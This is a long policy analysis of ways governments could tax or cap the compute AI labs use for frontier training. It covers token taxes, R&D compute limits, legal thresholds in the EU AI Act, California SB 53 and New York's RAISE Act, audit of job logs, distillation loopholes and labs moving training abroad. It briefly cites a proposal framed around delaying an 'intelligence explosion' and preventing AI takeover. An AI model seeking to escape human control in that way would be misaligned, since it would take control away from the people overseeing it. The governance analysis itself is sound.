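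A bill from Senator Bernie Moreno, a Republican, would tax large AI data centres an amount equal to the full value of any incentive that a state or town gives them. Virginia's equipment exemption would then be worthless to those data centres, because the federal government would collect whatever the state gave up.

These bills have to start again in the new Congress. Mayer Brown thinks a data-centre tax is unlikely to pass on its own but could become part of a larger law, such as the next infrastructure bill, which needs more than $100 billion of new revenue. Akin thinks the tax breaks are an easier target than the new excise, because Moreno and Senator Josh Hawley, another Republican, already support withdrawing some of them. Denying bonus depreciation under Warner's bill would raise an estimated $29.9 billion over ten years.

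### Tokens

A token tax applies to sales of a finished model's output. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, propose that labs pay a percentage of the price of the tokens they sell, collected in the customer's country. The tax would exempt AI companies with revenue below a threshold, as well as sales to other businesses.

A tax on token sales misses frontier training, because a lab doesn't sell the tokens its own coding agents produce or those a model generates as it attempts tasks in reinforcement learning.

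A token tax could even encourage training for a while. If a lab short of chips gives up $3 of sales for each dollar of computing it uses for training, as in the earlier example, a 10% token tax reduces that loss to $2.70, making training about 10% cheaper. With an elasticity of 1, that brings a run forward by more than three weeks. The tax also discourages training by lowering the revenue that labs use to attract investment and pay for research. felipecalerof points out this indirect effect, but notes that it doesn't control what labs can train.

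Irwin and colleagues have a different aim, which is to replace the tax revenue that governments would lose if AI took over people's jobs. They argue that tokens are a steadier tax base than FLOP for that purpose. If a software improvement halves the FLOP needed to write a website, a FLOP tax brings in half as much, although the website replaces the same amount of human work. They also rate a FLOP tax as a high risk to innovation and a token tax as a low one. A government that wants to slow frontier training would read that comparison as an argument for taxing FLOP.

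Tokens are hard to measure because different models divide the same text differently and may produce hidden tokens while reasoning. Irwin and colleagues would have cloud companies check the labs' counts. If that failed, the government would charge an average amount for each type of model, and as a last resort auditors would look inside the lab's systems. Reliable methods for the first two steps don't exist yet, so every audit would currently need inside access. The tax would also miss companies that run downloaded models on their own chips.

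felipecalerof suggests a variant for slowing job losses, in which the tax rate rises with the ability of the model. This would at least single out the newest models. But ability is hard to measure for tax purposes, and if the rate gets too high, customers will switch to open-weight models.

### None of the bills aims at frontier training

Wyden's white paper presents the tax as a way to raise money for communities and workers. It mentions training only once, in a list with inference, memory and storage, and includes a promise that the tax will not end data-centre construction or endanger America's lead in AI. The Senate Finance Committee's announcement of the draft, *Amid AI Boom, Wyden Unveils Proposals to Ensure Wage Security* (2026), also presents the excise as a way to fund help for workers.

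Salinas's bill would divide its revenue equally among conservation, housing, toxic-waste clean-up, highways and energy loans. Virginia's governor, Abigail Spanberger, defends her state's tax as a way to make data centres pay their fair share. Gallego's published tax applies to all of a data centre's revenue. He had earlier told reporters that residents shouldn't pay more for electricity because data centres had moved in, according to Phoenix New Times' *Gallego strikes middle ground on 'necessary evil' Arizona data centers*. The consumer group Public Citizen (2026) supports Wyden's excise and also wants a federal energy tax, with a discount for data centres that help lower household electricity rates.

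*AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That's Already Here*, by Gordon and Patel, mentions proposals to tax the computing power "to build or use AI models". Such a tax would cover training, but also the computing used to answer every customer's question. Ramzanali's list of 34 ways to tax AI includes taxes on robotaxis, water and surveillance advertising, but none on training runs or R&D compute.

A government can't restrain frontier training just by raising the rate in one of these bills, because at a rate high enough to have that effect, most of the burden would fall on people who don't train frontier models. That isn't a flaw in taxes meant to pay for power lines or retraining.

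### Final runs or all R&D?

A tax on final runs is the narrowest option. Suppose the example lab spends $100 on computing, about $7 of it on final runs. With an elasticity of 1, a 100% tax halves those runs and costs the lab about $3.40. It also delays a model of given ability by about three months, according to the earlier estimate.

A 100% tax on all R&D compute costs the same lab $34. On Whitfill and colleagues' assumption, it eventually raises the delay to about five months. On these numbers, the government takes ten times as much from the lab for at most two more months of delay.

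But an elasticity of 1 is much less plausible for such a narrow tax. The lab could keep its final runs at full size by adding 7% to its computing budget. It would have to add 68% to do the same under a 100% tax on R&D compute. A lab could easily ignore the first tax, but the second would force most labs to change their plans. The government could respond by taxing final runs at 1,000%, which would be about as expensive to ignore as the 100% tax on R&D.

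A tax on final runs also leaves experiments untaxed. A lab might run more of them and find better methods, which would offset some of the tax's restraint. felipecalerof therefore prefers to restrict R&D compute as a whole. He would let a lab exceed its R&D cap if regulators approved its evidence that it could manage faster progress safely, which would give the lab a commercial reason to invest in safety research.

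The problem is deciding what counts as R&D. Running a model to answer a customer is inference, but running it to write data for its successor is R&D. Running it for the lab's finance department is neither. felipecalerof suggests counting any computing that the company controls and whose output benefits R&D in some way. As a rough check, an auditor can subtract inference from the company's total computing, though this works only if the company reports its inference honestly.

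Proposals also differ on which unit to tax. felipecalerof would count FLOP, including those in failed runs, on the grounds that chip-hours and spending are easier to manipulate. Dean and Larsen would count chip-hours, converting different chips into a common unit. The choice affects how heavily the tax falls on experiments compared with final runs. If an experiment uses its chips at 15% of top speed and a final run uses them at 35%, a tax per FLOP charges the experiment less than half as much for each chip-hour. Chip-hours would therefore suit a government worried about experiments, while FLOP would suit one worried about the largest run.

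### Two ways to control R&D compute

The AI Futures Project has published two proposals that control the same thing without a tax. The August proposal, by Lifland and colleagues, would reserve 70% of computing for customers and 25% for published safety research, leaving the example lab 5% for private development.

Under the publication rule, auditors don't have to decide whether a project is safety research or capabilities research in disguise. They only check that the company has published the code and results, with limited exceptions. A lab gains little from hiding valuable capabilities work in its safety budget if its rivals can read the results, and outsiders can spot blatant violations. However, some useful safety research also makes models more capable or would be dangerous to publish, and auditors must make more judgments as the rule allows more exceptions.

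Lifland and colleagues also propose that the government measure the abilities of frontier models and adjust the minimum shares accordingly. They suggest a combined score such as the Epoch Capabilities Index, with some secret tests to make it harder to game.

In their November proposal, Dean and Larsen would count a project as capabilities work if it has any positive effect on capabilities, even when it also helps safety. They admit that capabilities work is hard to define precisely, but think the exact line matters little as long as work that greatly improves capabilities can't be exempt. The company would then move computing from capabilities R&D to other uses. The table shows one of their examples.

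| Use of computing | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Serving customers | 19% | 51% |
| Serving customers, with output used in training | 2% | 1% |
| Misuse classifiers | 4% | 11% |
| Capabilities R&D | 64% | 19% |
| Other R&D, including safety | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

Customers would get about two and a half times as much computing, but the labs' earnings from it wouldn't grow in proportion, because prices would have to fall to attract the extra use. If demand responds as Demirer and colleagues estimated, customers' total spending would hardly change.

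A stricter version would cap capabilities work at 15% of a company's compute from January 2027. The blog edition of Larsen and Dean's *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (2026) roughly estimates that this would delay an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems rapidly improve their successors, by a year.

A simple calculation gives a similar figure. Capabilities work, including customer use that feeds training, falls from 66% of the lab's compute to 15%, a 4.4-fold cut. If the lab's total compute quadruples every year, it takes about 13 months for 15% of the new total to equal 66% of the old one. A tax would need a rate of about 340% to produce the same cut at a lab with a fixed R&D budget.

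The calculation also shows that a constant share, like a constant tax, sets the lab back only once, and its R&D compute then grows as fast as before. Larsen and Dean say a year is most likely not enough to prevent an AI takeover. They want governments to use the time to agree on something more durable, such as MIRI's international agreement. They also say they published quickly and aren't very confident in any particular detail.

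### Can an auditor check the numbers?

A tax on R&D compute would need similar records to a cap. In the November proposal, a company logs every job on its chips, including who started it, how many chip-hours it used, and which model and data it involved. AI systems and human reviewers sort the jobs into categories. The company then publishes the totals, perhaps every two weeks, with an estimate of the error. It also describes some randomly chosen projects that it classed as non-capabilities work. An independent auditor checks the result.

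This works only if false reports have serious consequences. Dean and Larsen suggest starting with the safety frameworks that California's SB 53 already requires, then moving the figures into financial disclosures or binding regulation as soon as possible. Executives would then have a personal reason to check that their own company's numbers are right. Executives could still lie, staff could still mislead them, and companies could still leave computing out of the reported total or put capabilities work in the wrong category.

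Dean and Larsen concede that the basic version isn't robust enough to verify a slowdown, since labs would have strong reasons to undermine it. They estimate that with additional measures, auditors could limit the error to about 6% even if labs tried to undermine the system, but that system doesn't exist yet.

How much an error of that size matters depends on the rule. Suppose it means that 6% of a lab's total compute is in the wrong category:

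- Under a 100% tax on R&D compute, the government would miss about 9% of what the example lab owes. Many ordinary taxes do worse.
- Under a 15% cap, the lab could really be using 21%, and the delay in the calculation above would shrink from 13 months to about 10.
- Under a tax on final runs, the error would be almost as large as the whole tax base. An auditor would have to look for large single jobs instead of relying on the totals.

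Tax officials could use the same disclosures, and a company could start publishing them before any law required it. Larsen and Dean hope that if one lab can prove it has slowed down, others will feel pressure to follow. Regulators could also adopt a system that companies had already tested, which would make a later law quicker to write.

### Keeping the rules to frontier firms

Few companies could afford to log and classify every job on their chips, and making small companies do it would achieve little. Lifland and colleagues define pacing as controlling when AI systems above a specified level of capability appear, so companies working below that level aren't the target. Dean and Larsen also raise the option of pacing only frontier companies. For the same reason, felipecalerof would tax R&D compute only above a threshold.

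A capability test fits the purpose best, but spending is easier to check in advance. Wyden's white paper, though not about pacing, contains a usable example, a threshold of $2 billion a year in spending on data-centre services. A threshold like that would cover OpenAI and Anthropic and exclude nearly every start-up, although a lab with its own data centres would need an equivalent test. It would also cover some very large companies that just use a lot of cloud computing. A bank in that position would owe nothing once it showed that it trains no general-purpose models.

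## Where should the threshold sit, and how should the rate rise above it?

A government can charge a fixed sum for any training run that crosses a threshold, or it can tax each FLOP above the threshold. The two forms affect the largest labs very differently.

### A lump charge or a rate

In the two-lab example, compute costs $100 million per 10^26 FLOP. Lab A gains $693 million from each doubling of compute and trains with 10^27 FLOP, while the much smaller Lab B trains with 10^26. Suppose the government sets a threshold of 2 × 10^26 FLOP and taxes compute above it at 100%.

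Each further 10^26 FLOP now costs Lab A $200 million. Its best size is 693 ÷ (0.693 × 200) = 5 units, or 5 × 10^26 FLOP, the same as under a tax with no threshold. It owes tax on only three of the five units, so it pays $300 million instead of $500 million. Lab B stays below the threshold, so it pays no tax and does not change its plans.

Now suppose the government instead charges $200 million for any run above the threshold, whatever its size. Lab A compares its planned run with one that stops at the threshold:

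- Going from 2 to 10 units is 2.32 doublings, which earn 2.32 × $693 million = $1,609 million.
- The eight extra units cost $800 million.
- Crossing the threshold is therefore worth $809 million.

Lab A pays the $200 million and trains at 10^27 FLOP as planned. Once it has paid, a smaller run would not reduce its tax.

A third lab, Lab C, gains $208 million per doubling of compute and would train at 3 × 10^26 FLOP without a tax. Going from 2 × 10^26 to 3 × 10^26 FLOP earns it $122 million and costs $100 million. Crossing the threshold is therefore worth only $22 million to Lab C, so the lump charge keeps it at the threshold.

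| | No tax | 100% rate above 2 × 10^26 | $200 million lump charge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lab A's run | 10^27 | 5 × 10^26 | 10^27 |
| Lab A's tax | – | $300 million | $200 million |
| Lab C's run | 3 × 10^26 | 2 × 10^26 | 2 × 10^26 |
| Lab B's run | 10^26 | 10^26 | 10^26 |
| Lab A's run if its gain per doubling triples | 3 × 10^27 | 1.5 × 10^27 | 3 × 10^27 |

Raising the lump charge doesn't solve the problem. A charge below $809 million leaves Lab A's run at full size, while a higher one pushes the lab down to the threshold and raises no money, like a ban. No lump charge therefore makes Lab A train at 5 × 10^26. If the lab's gain per doubling triples, crossing the threshold becomes worth $5.3 billion, and the charge would have to exceed that to keep the lab from crossing.

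A charge on each FLOP above the threshold therefore restrains the largest runs, while a lump-sum charge mostly stops labs that are trying to catch up. A lump-sum charge is still a sensible way to recover the cost of supervising large labs.

### Crowding below the line

Economists call a cluster of taxpayers just below a threshold "bunching". In the example, the $200 million charge keeps below the threshold every lab that would otherwise have used between 2 and 5.4 × 10^26 FLOP. Even a $10 million charge does this to labs that would have used up to 2.7 × 10^26, because a lab gains little from the last part of its run. The 100% rate also causes bunching, but only among labs that would have used between 2 and 4 × 10^26. Labs that would have used more shrink their runs but stay above the threshold.

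Real taxpayers bunch too. Emmanuel Saez found in 2010 that self-employed Americans clustered at the income where a tax credit stopped growing, while people who only earned wages did not. Employers report wages to the tax office, but the self-employed report their own income, as labs would report their own compute. In Pakistan, where crossing an income threshold once raised the tax rate on a person's whole income, Henrik Kleven and Mazhar Waseem found large clusters just below each threshold. They also found many people just above one who would have kept more money by earning less, a mistake that a frontier lab with tax lawyers is less likely to make.

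Regulation has the same effect. French companies take on extra duties when they reach 50 employees, and far more of them report 49 employees than 50.

Nvidia's response to American export rules shows how quickly an AI company can design for a limit. The rules of October 2022 covered fast chips with connections of at least 600 gigabytes a second. About a month later, Nvidia was offering China the A800, with connections of 400. A year after the first rules, the government dropped the connection test and limited processing power instead. Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, had about 15% of the H100's processing speed but faster memory, which suited it to inference. The government didn't require a licence for it until April 2025. Both times, Nvidia reduced what the rule measured only as far as it had to, and kept or improved the rest.

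### The thresholds now in law

Three laws use a training-compute threshold. None of them taxes compute, but their definitions are the obvious starting point for a tax.

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities when its training used more than 10^25 FLOP in total. The company must then test the model, reduce serious risks and report incidents. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 27* explains that a company that can foresee crossing the threshold may have to notify the European Commission before training ends. The Commission can also designate a model on its own initiative and change the threshold without a new law. The EU delayed other parts of the act in July 2026, but National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that the rules for general-purpose models stayed on schedule.

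California's SB 53 covers a general-purpose model if its training used "computing power greater than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations". According to the copy in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), every developer of such a model must publish a report about it and report serious incidents. The heavier duties, such as publishing and following a safety framework, apply only if the developer and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue the year before.

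New York's RAISE Act now uses the same definitions, and Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* says enforcement starts in January 2027. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* also requires large developers to share the cost of running the office that supervises them, which is close to a lump-sum charge. If the office cost $10 million a year and five companies split it equally, each would pay $2 million, or less than 1% of the cost of a 10^26 run.

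| Law | Threshold | Compute that counts | Size test for the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Above 10^25 FLOP | Pre-training, synthetic data generation, fine-tuning and other work to improve the model before release | None |
| California SB 53 | Above 10^26 operations | The original run, fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications | $500 million in revenue for the heavier duties |
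| New York RAISE Act | Above 10^26 operations | Same as California | Same as California |

The models are hard to count because labs rarely publish the size of their training runs. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) reports that about 20 models appeared to exceed 10^25 FLOP at the end of 2024, and no known model exceeded 10^26. Fewer than ten developers had gone above 1.5 × 10^25. *Landmark laws for AI transparency* (Shen and Lim) uses Epoch AI's data to plot later models, including GPT-4.5 and Grok 4, against California's threshold of 10^26 FLOP. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4, released in July 2025, used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, five times that threshold.

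Nobody seems to have published an exact count for late 2026. Iyngkarran Kumar and Sam Manning forecast in 2025 that between 103 and 306 models would exceed 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, and between 45 and 148 would exceed 10^26. Far fewer companies have heavier duties in California and New York. OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceXAI all have far more than $500 million in revenue, and few other companies have both that much revenue and a training run above 10^26 FLOP.

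### What counts towards the threshold

*The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* notes that there is no agreed standard for measuring training compute, and that estimates usually cover only the final pre-training run, leaving out test runs and everything after pre-training.

Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, recommend that the threshold keep counting only pre-training compute. Fine-tuning usually took about 1% as much compute as pre-training, and the largest share they knew of for a language model was about 14%. Many companies also fine-tune the same model repeatedly, so regulators would have to keep remeasuring its compute. They accept that work after pre-training can improve a model as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute would.

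Their advice made sense for a reporting rule in 2024, but it would create a large loophole in a tax in 2026. xAI's launch chart for Grok 4 showed about as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pre-training. In the example, if a 100% tax exempted reinforcement learning, a lab would save $100 million for every 10^26 FLOP it moved there from pre-training.

As a compromise, Pistillo and Villalobos suggest counting fine-tuning only when it exceeds 15% of the original training compute. They calculate that about 14.4% more compute produces the smallest improvement that researchers can reliably detect. But in a tax, the 15% rule would give developers another threshold to bunch below. On a run of 2 × 10^26 FLOP, it would exempt up to 3 × 10^25 FLOP of fine-tuning, saving the developer up to $30 million in tax at a 100% rate. It is simpler to count everything the developer does to its own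 model, as California and New York already do.

The EU goes further. PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* reports that companies must also count the compute used to generate synthetic data, which some labs now produce in enormous quantities. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines describe two ways to estimate compute, one based on the hardware and the other on the model's architecture, so an auditor could use one to check the other.

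### FLOP or dollars?

A threshold in FLOP rewards labs for finding better methods, because gains in algorithmic efficiency aren't taxed. Setting it in dollars instead rewards them for finding cheaper compute, and allows larger runs below the threshold as prices fall. If a dollar buys 49% more compute each year, a fixed dollar threshold allows runs more than seven times as large after five years.

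SB 1047, the California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, covered training runs that used more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices, according to the California State Assembly. At autumn 2026 prices, a run of 10^26 FLOP costs at least $220 million, so any run above the compute threshold would also exceed the cost threshold. If prices fell at the usual rate, a 10^26 run would cost less than $100 million after about two years, and the bill would no longer have covered it.

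A dollar threshold protects small companies because, unlike a fixed compute threshold, it doesn't get cheaper to reach every year. But it also weakens restraint, since falling prices let companies train with more compute before they reach it. The amount of compute it allows also changes with the market. A training run that cost $100 million at one-year contract prices in October 2025 would have cost $138 million in March 2026. A company using its own chips has no rental bill, which is why SB 1047 relied on average cloud prices.

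FLOP are the better unit for the threshold if the aim is to restrain large runs. The tax rate can still be a percentage of the market price of compute, so the tax doesn't become trivial or crushing as that price changes.

### One run or one company's year?

A threshold for each run exempts experiments and medium-sized models, but it gives a lab a reason to divide one run into several. The lab can stop just below the threshold, declare the model finished and then start a "new" run from that model, though it can't simply train two half-sized models and combine them into one large one. Counting compute cumulatively across runs prevents a lab from avoiding the threshold by restarting, provided the same company does all the work.

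A compute threshold may miss a model that two companies train in turn. In California and New York, a "frontier developer" is a person who has used, or intends to use, enough compute to cross the threshold. If one company trains a model with 6 × 10^25 FLOP and another continues the training with 6 × 10^25 more, the model is above 10^26 but neither company has used that much. New York's definition of a person includes a group "acting in concert", which should cover a deliberate division of the work. California's definitions have no such phrase, and they explicitly count affiliates together only when measuring revenue.

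The EU's rule for modified models has a similar weakness. Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* explains that a company that modifies someone else's model generally becomes responsible for it only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. If the company can't estimate the original compute, it uses a fixed threshold, which ArtificialIntelligenceAct.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* gives as a third of 10^25 FLOP for models in the systemic-risk class. If each company in a chain added just under a third and treated the previous company's model as the original, the model would have had about ten times its initial compute after eight steps. Few companies would do this to avoid paperwork, but some might do it to avoid a tax of hundreds of millions of dollars.

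Under a yearly threshold for each company, a lab gains nothing by dividing a training run, but it can lower its tax by setting up more companies, each with its own tax-free amount. If every company could use 2 × 10^26 FLOP a year tax-free, an extra subsidiary would save Lab A up to $200 million. Officials could use ownership records to add up the compute of a lab's subsidiaries, but an independent contractor that does all its work for one lab is a harder case.

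A yearly threshold also can't distinguish one huge run from a thousand small ones. A government that worries most about the largest models would need a separate rule for single runs.

### Should the threshold move?

If the largest training run grows fivefold a year, it becomes ten times larger in about 17 months. A fixed threshold that starts at the frontier will soon cover the labs behind it, and later fairly ordinary models. Heim and Koessler give this as a reason to raise thresholds over time, since more companies with fewer resources will cross them. But they also note that better methods let labs build equally capable models with less compute, which is a reason to lower thresholds.

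Whether the threshold should fall or rise over time depends on what the tax is for. If training methods become three times as efficient each year, a government that wants to keep taxing models of a given ability would have to cut a threshold of 2 × 10^26 FLOP to about 2 × 10^25 after two years, and many more companies would owe the tax. A government that only wants to slow the frontier can raise the threshold each year, so that companies behind the frontier don't owe the tax.

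The threshold could rise automatically if it were set at, say, a tenth of the largest training run so far. Kumar and Manning forecast that such a definition would cover a stable 14 to 16 new models a year through 2028. Like a tax on record-breaking runs, it rewards labs for staying behind the leader and requires officials to know the size of the largest run. It also lets a lab that sets a record raise its own tax-free amount. If the threshold moved immediately, every ten extra FLOP in a record run would exempt one more FLOP from the tax, so a 100% rate would effectively be 90%.

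A published schedule avoids these problems. For example, the threshold could double every year, while the largest runs would otherwise grow fivefold. felipecalerof suggests setting such a path in advance and letting it continue unless officials override it, because central decisions may be too slow to keep up with AI. California's process for updating its definitions is weaker because it produces only recommendations, which the legislature can ignore. From January 2027, the state's technology department must recommend changes every year, with a preference for tests that companies can apply before training and outsiders can verify.

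### Model or company?

California and New York combine a test for the model with a revenue test for the company. The revenue test exempts small firms, but it also exempts a lab with billions from investors and no product to sell. Such a lab could train a frontier model for a year or more before its revenue reached $500 million.

New York's original bill would have handled that case better. According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, it combined the 10^26 threshold with a $100 million test for the cost of training. The final version replaced this with California's definitions. An earlier text from the New York State Senate also tested whether a developer had spent more than $100 million on compute in total. Spending or FLOP is a better test than revenue for a compute tax, because the tax is meant to influence what a lab trains, whether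 or not it has customers yet.

### Getting the ability without the FLOP

Even under a well-drafted threshold, labs can still look for other ways to make a model more capable. One is distillation, in which a new model learns from the outputs of a larger one. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that reusing existing models in this way can cut the compute needed by a factor of up to about ten. A model trained with 2 × 10^26 FLOP could then match one trained from scratch with 2 × 10^27.

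The tenfold figure is based mostly on small language models and on software agents that learn by trial and error, so it may not hold at the frontier. In another comparison in the same paper, the best distilled models needed 60% less compute, only a 2.5-fold saving. Distillation helps followers catch up more than it helps leaders advance, because a distilled model usually performs worse than its teacher, although related methods can produce a better one.

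A lab could also train a large teacher model, never release it, and sell only a small model distilled from it. A rule that applies at release might miss the teacher. A tax on training would cover the teacher if the lab reports every run, but it still can't charge a lab for learning from a foreign or openly available model. The earlier New York text defined distillation, and its test for developers covered models that cost as little as $5 million to train. The current definitions don't mention distillation. Pistillo and Villalobos would apply the rules to any model whose teacher was above the threshold, but proving which model was the teacher could be difficult.

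Labs can also spend more compute when they run a model, for example by letting it reason longer or try many answers. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that using 100 to 1,000 times the normal inference compute can usually substitute for about a hundredfold increase in training compute. This is far too expensive for ordinary chat, but it could be worthwhile for a few very valuable tasks, such as improving the lab's own AI. A tax on R&D compute would cover that use, but a tax on training runs would not.

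### Rates that rise

In his 2023 notes on AI tax policy, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argues for a tax on training that grows faster than the size of the run. He would base it on compute, model size and the amount of data, but compute alone is enough because it already reflects the other two.

Suppose the tax rate in the example starts at zero at 2 × 10^26 FLOP and rises by a third of the price of compute for every further 10^26. Lab A again trains at 5 × 10^26, where the rate on its last FLOP is 100%. It pays $150 million, half as much as under the flat rate, because its earlier FLOP were taxed less. Lab C no longer stops at the threshold, because the rate doesn't jump there. It trains at about 2.5 × 10^26 and pays $5 million.

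The rising rate matters more as the market grows. If Lab A's gain per doubling triples, it trains at 9 × 10^26 FLOP under the rising rate and 1.5 × 10^27 under the flat rate. The rising tax on its last FLOP is then 233%, without any new law. A constant rate weakens over time, and the rising rate partly offsets this.

A rising rate makes splitting a company more profitable. A company that used 9 × 10^26 FLOP in a year would owe $817 million, but two companies that used half as much each would owe a combined $208 million. Mowshowitz concedes that officials would have to detect and monitor training, though he thinks this is easier than policing the use of models. Anyone who finds a model in use can ask for proof that its developer paid the tax.

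felipecalerof's layered design puts the rising rate on a company's yearly R&D compute, just below his hard cap. The separate limit on single runs prevents a lab from putting its whole allowance into one enormous model. That limit also works sooner, because restricting R&D mainly slows the methods that future models will use. He admits that company limits may not be enough if labs keep learning from each other and from published research, in which case a government would need a limit for the whole field. He leaves the numbers open.

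### One design with numbers

For a government that wants to slow the frontier without stopping it, the layered design could start like this:

| Company's R&D compute in the year | Tax on each FLOP in the band, as a share of the market price |
|---|---|
| First 10^27 FLOP | 0% |
| 10^27 to 3 × 10^27 | 50% |
| 3 × 10^27 to 6 × 10^27 | 100% |
| 6 × 10^27 to 10^28 | 200% |
| Above 10^28 | Forbidden |

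No single run could exceed 2 × 10^27 FLOP, including all work on the model before and after pre-training. All the FLOP limits would double each year unless the government changed them. Officials would add together the FLOP of companies that are under common control or divide a project between them. They would publish the market price each January. At autumn 2026 rents, the first 10^27 FLOP cost between $2.2 billion and $5.1 billion, so nearly every company would owe nothing.

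Take a lab that would otherwise use 8 × 10^27 FLOP for R&D, roughly what half of OpenAI's planned 2026 compute spending would buy. With a fixed budget, it can afford 5 × 10^27 under the tax, and three-eighths of its budget goes to the government. If its untaxed compute would have quadrupled each year, the following years look like this:

| Year | R&D compute without the rule | R&D compute under the rule |
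|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 × 10^27 | 5 × 10^27 |
| 2 | 3.2 × 10^28 | 1.6 × 10^28 |
| 3 | 1.28 × 10^29 | 4 × 10^28 (the cap) |

The tax restrains growth for two years, and then the cap limits it to a doubling each year. That limit matters more than any of the tax rates, and nobody has good evidence on what it should be. A government that cared only about the danger could choose a lower limit, at a higher cost to the lab and its customers.

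The tax is weakest at the boundary between R&D and a lab's other uses of its chips. A lab that passes off 10^27 FLOP of experiments as work for customers saves at least $2.2 billion in the 100% band and twice that in the 200% band. The main evidence against the lab would be its own job logs, and auditors have not yet shown that they can check such logs when a lab is trying to deceive them. Until audits improve, a government would be safer relying on the limit on single runs, which is easier to enforce, and keeping tax rates low enough that honest reporting costs a lab less than getting caught.

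## Could labs move their training abroad?

A government can tax or limit only training within its jurisdiction, so a lab could try to avoid the rules by moving its training runs, chips, staff or legal seat to another country. Which of these moves works depends on whether the law applies to training done inside the country or to companies based there.

### What would have to move

A training run is the easiest thing for a lab to move because it consists of code and data. A lab that rents its chips from a cloud company could send both to a foreign data centre within days, and its researchers could supervise the run from California. But the lab would need a very large number of unused chips at one site or a few closely connected sites.

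Most of the world's AI chips are in the United States. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that 72% of the AI computing power supplied since 2022 ended up there and about 10% in China. The American share rose from 60–63% a year between 2022 and 2024 to 78% in the first half of 2026, according to Banyan Hill's *Chart of the Week*, an investor newsletter that uses Epoch AI's figures.

That leaves about 18% for all other countries. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) puts the world total at 17.1 million H100-equivalents, so these countries have roughly 3 million. A lab would need about 370,000 of them to finish a run of 10^27 FLOP in three months at 35% utilisation. These countries have enough chips for one such run, but the chips are scattered across many sites and most are already committed to customers.

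A lab could train abroad and use its American chips to serve customers. How much foreign capacity it needs depends on the tax. If final runs use 5% of OpenAI's compute, the company could escape a tax on those runs by placing that share abroad. A tax on all R&D compute is much harder to escape, because OpenAI would have to place about half its compute abroad. If Anthropic did the same, the two companies, which together have 15–20% of the world's AI compute, would take up about half of the AI compute outside the United States and China.

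Shipping installed chips abroad makes little sense unless a building with enough power is ready for them. A lab would more likely install its next chips abroad. If it triples its stock of chips in a year and puts all the new ones in foreign data centres, two-thirds of its computing will be abroad by the end of that year.

New sites take longer. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the largest go from empty land to operation in under two years, but doesn't give times by country. American projects move faster than those in most other countries, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), although grid capacity, permits and political opposition are starting to slow them. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* projects that Europe will have about 2 gigawatts of AI data centres by the end of 2026, enough for at most 1.6 million H100s, and almost 21 gigawatts by 2031. The forecast assumes companies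 build most of what they have announced.

A lab that moves only its training run abroad can leave its staff where they are, unless the law also covers anyone who directs a large run from inside the country. In that case, the people directing the run would have to move too. Some labs already have researchers in other countries, and Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London. But many employees would refuse to emigrate, and others would need visas.

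A company can move its legal seat abroad with a shareholder vote and a merger. The move doesn't avoid a tax on chips or training runs inside the country, and it may not avoid a tax on domestic companies either. Since 2004, American tax law has generally treated a company that moves abroad as still American if its old shareholders own at least 80% of the new foreign parent, unless the company already does substantial business in the new country.

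The times for staff and the legal seat in this table are rough guesses.

| What moves | Time needed | Main obstacle | Rule it could escape |
|---|---|---|---|
| One run | Days to weeks, if chips are free | Few large clusters abroad | Rule on training inside the country |
| New chips | Up to two years or more for a large site | Power, permits, export licences | Rule on training inside the country |
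| Staff | Months to years | Visas and unwilling employees | Rule on people who direct runs |
| Legal seat | About a year | Tax law and shareholders | Rule on domestic companies |

### How much would a lab gain by leaving?

In the two-lab example, Lab A trains at 5 × 10^26 FLOP under a ban on larger runs, under a flat 100% tax, and under a 100% tax on compute above 2 × 10^26 FLOP. The smaller run costs it $193 million in profit in each case. The threshold tax takes another $300 million and the flat tax another $500 million, so Lab A would gain $193 million by escaping the ban, $493 million by escaping the threshold tax, and $693 million by escaping the flat tax.

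Moving also costs something. Suppose computing is more expensive abroad by a fraction c. Lab A would still spend $1 billion on its run, as it does at any price in this example, and the higher price would reduce its profit by:

$1 billion × ln(1 + c)

Lab A gains from leaving as long as this is less than what the rule costs it.

| Rule | Gain per run from escaping | Lab A leaves if foreign computing costs less than | Gain from escaping if Lab A's gain per doubling triples |
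|---|---|---|---|
| Ban above 5 × 10^26 | $193 million | 21% extra | $2.9 billion |
| 100% tax above 2 × 10^26 | $493 million | 64% extra | $1.9 billion |
| Flat 100% tax | $693 million | 100% extra | $2.1 billion |

A tax gives Lab A a stronger motive to leave than a ban that results in the same training run, because the tax also takes revenue from the lab. As before, the ban gives the stronger motive when the market grows, so a government that expects fast growth can't assume that a ban will stop its labs from leaving.

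The government can weaken a lab's motive to leave by returning the tax money. If it pays Lab A a fixed $500 million a year to stay, and the lab does one run a year, the gain from escaping the flat tax drops to $193 million, the same as under the ban. The payment must not depend on the size of the run, or it would cancel the tax. It must also stop if the lab trains elsewhere, because otherwise the lab would have as much reason to leave as before.

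Since 1992, Sweden has charged operators of large boilers for their nitrogen oxide emissions and returned the money in proportion to the energy they produce. A government could likewise return a training tax in proportion to the tokens each lab sells, though this would subsidise inference. The refund would also leave nothing for the treasury, so it suits a tax meant to restrain training rather than raise revenue.

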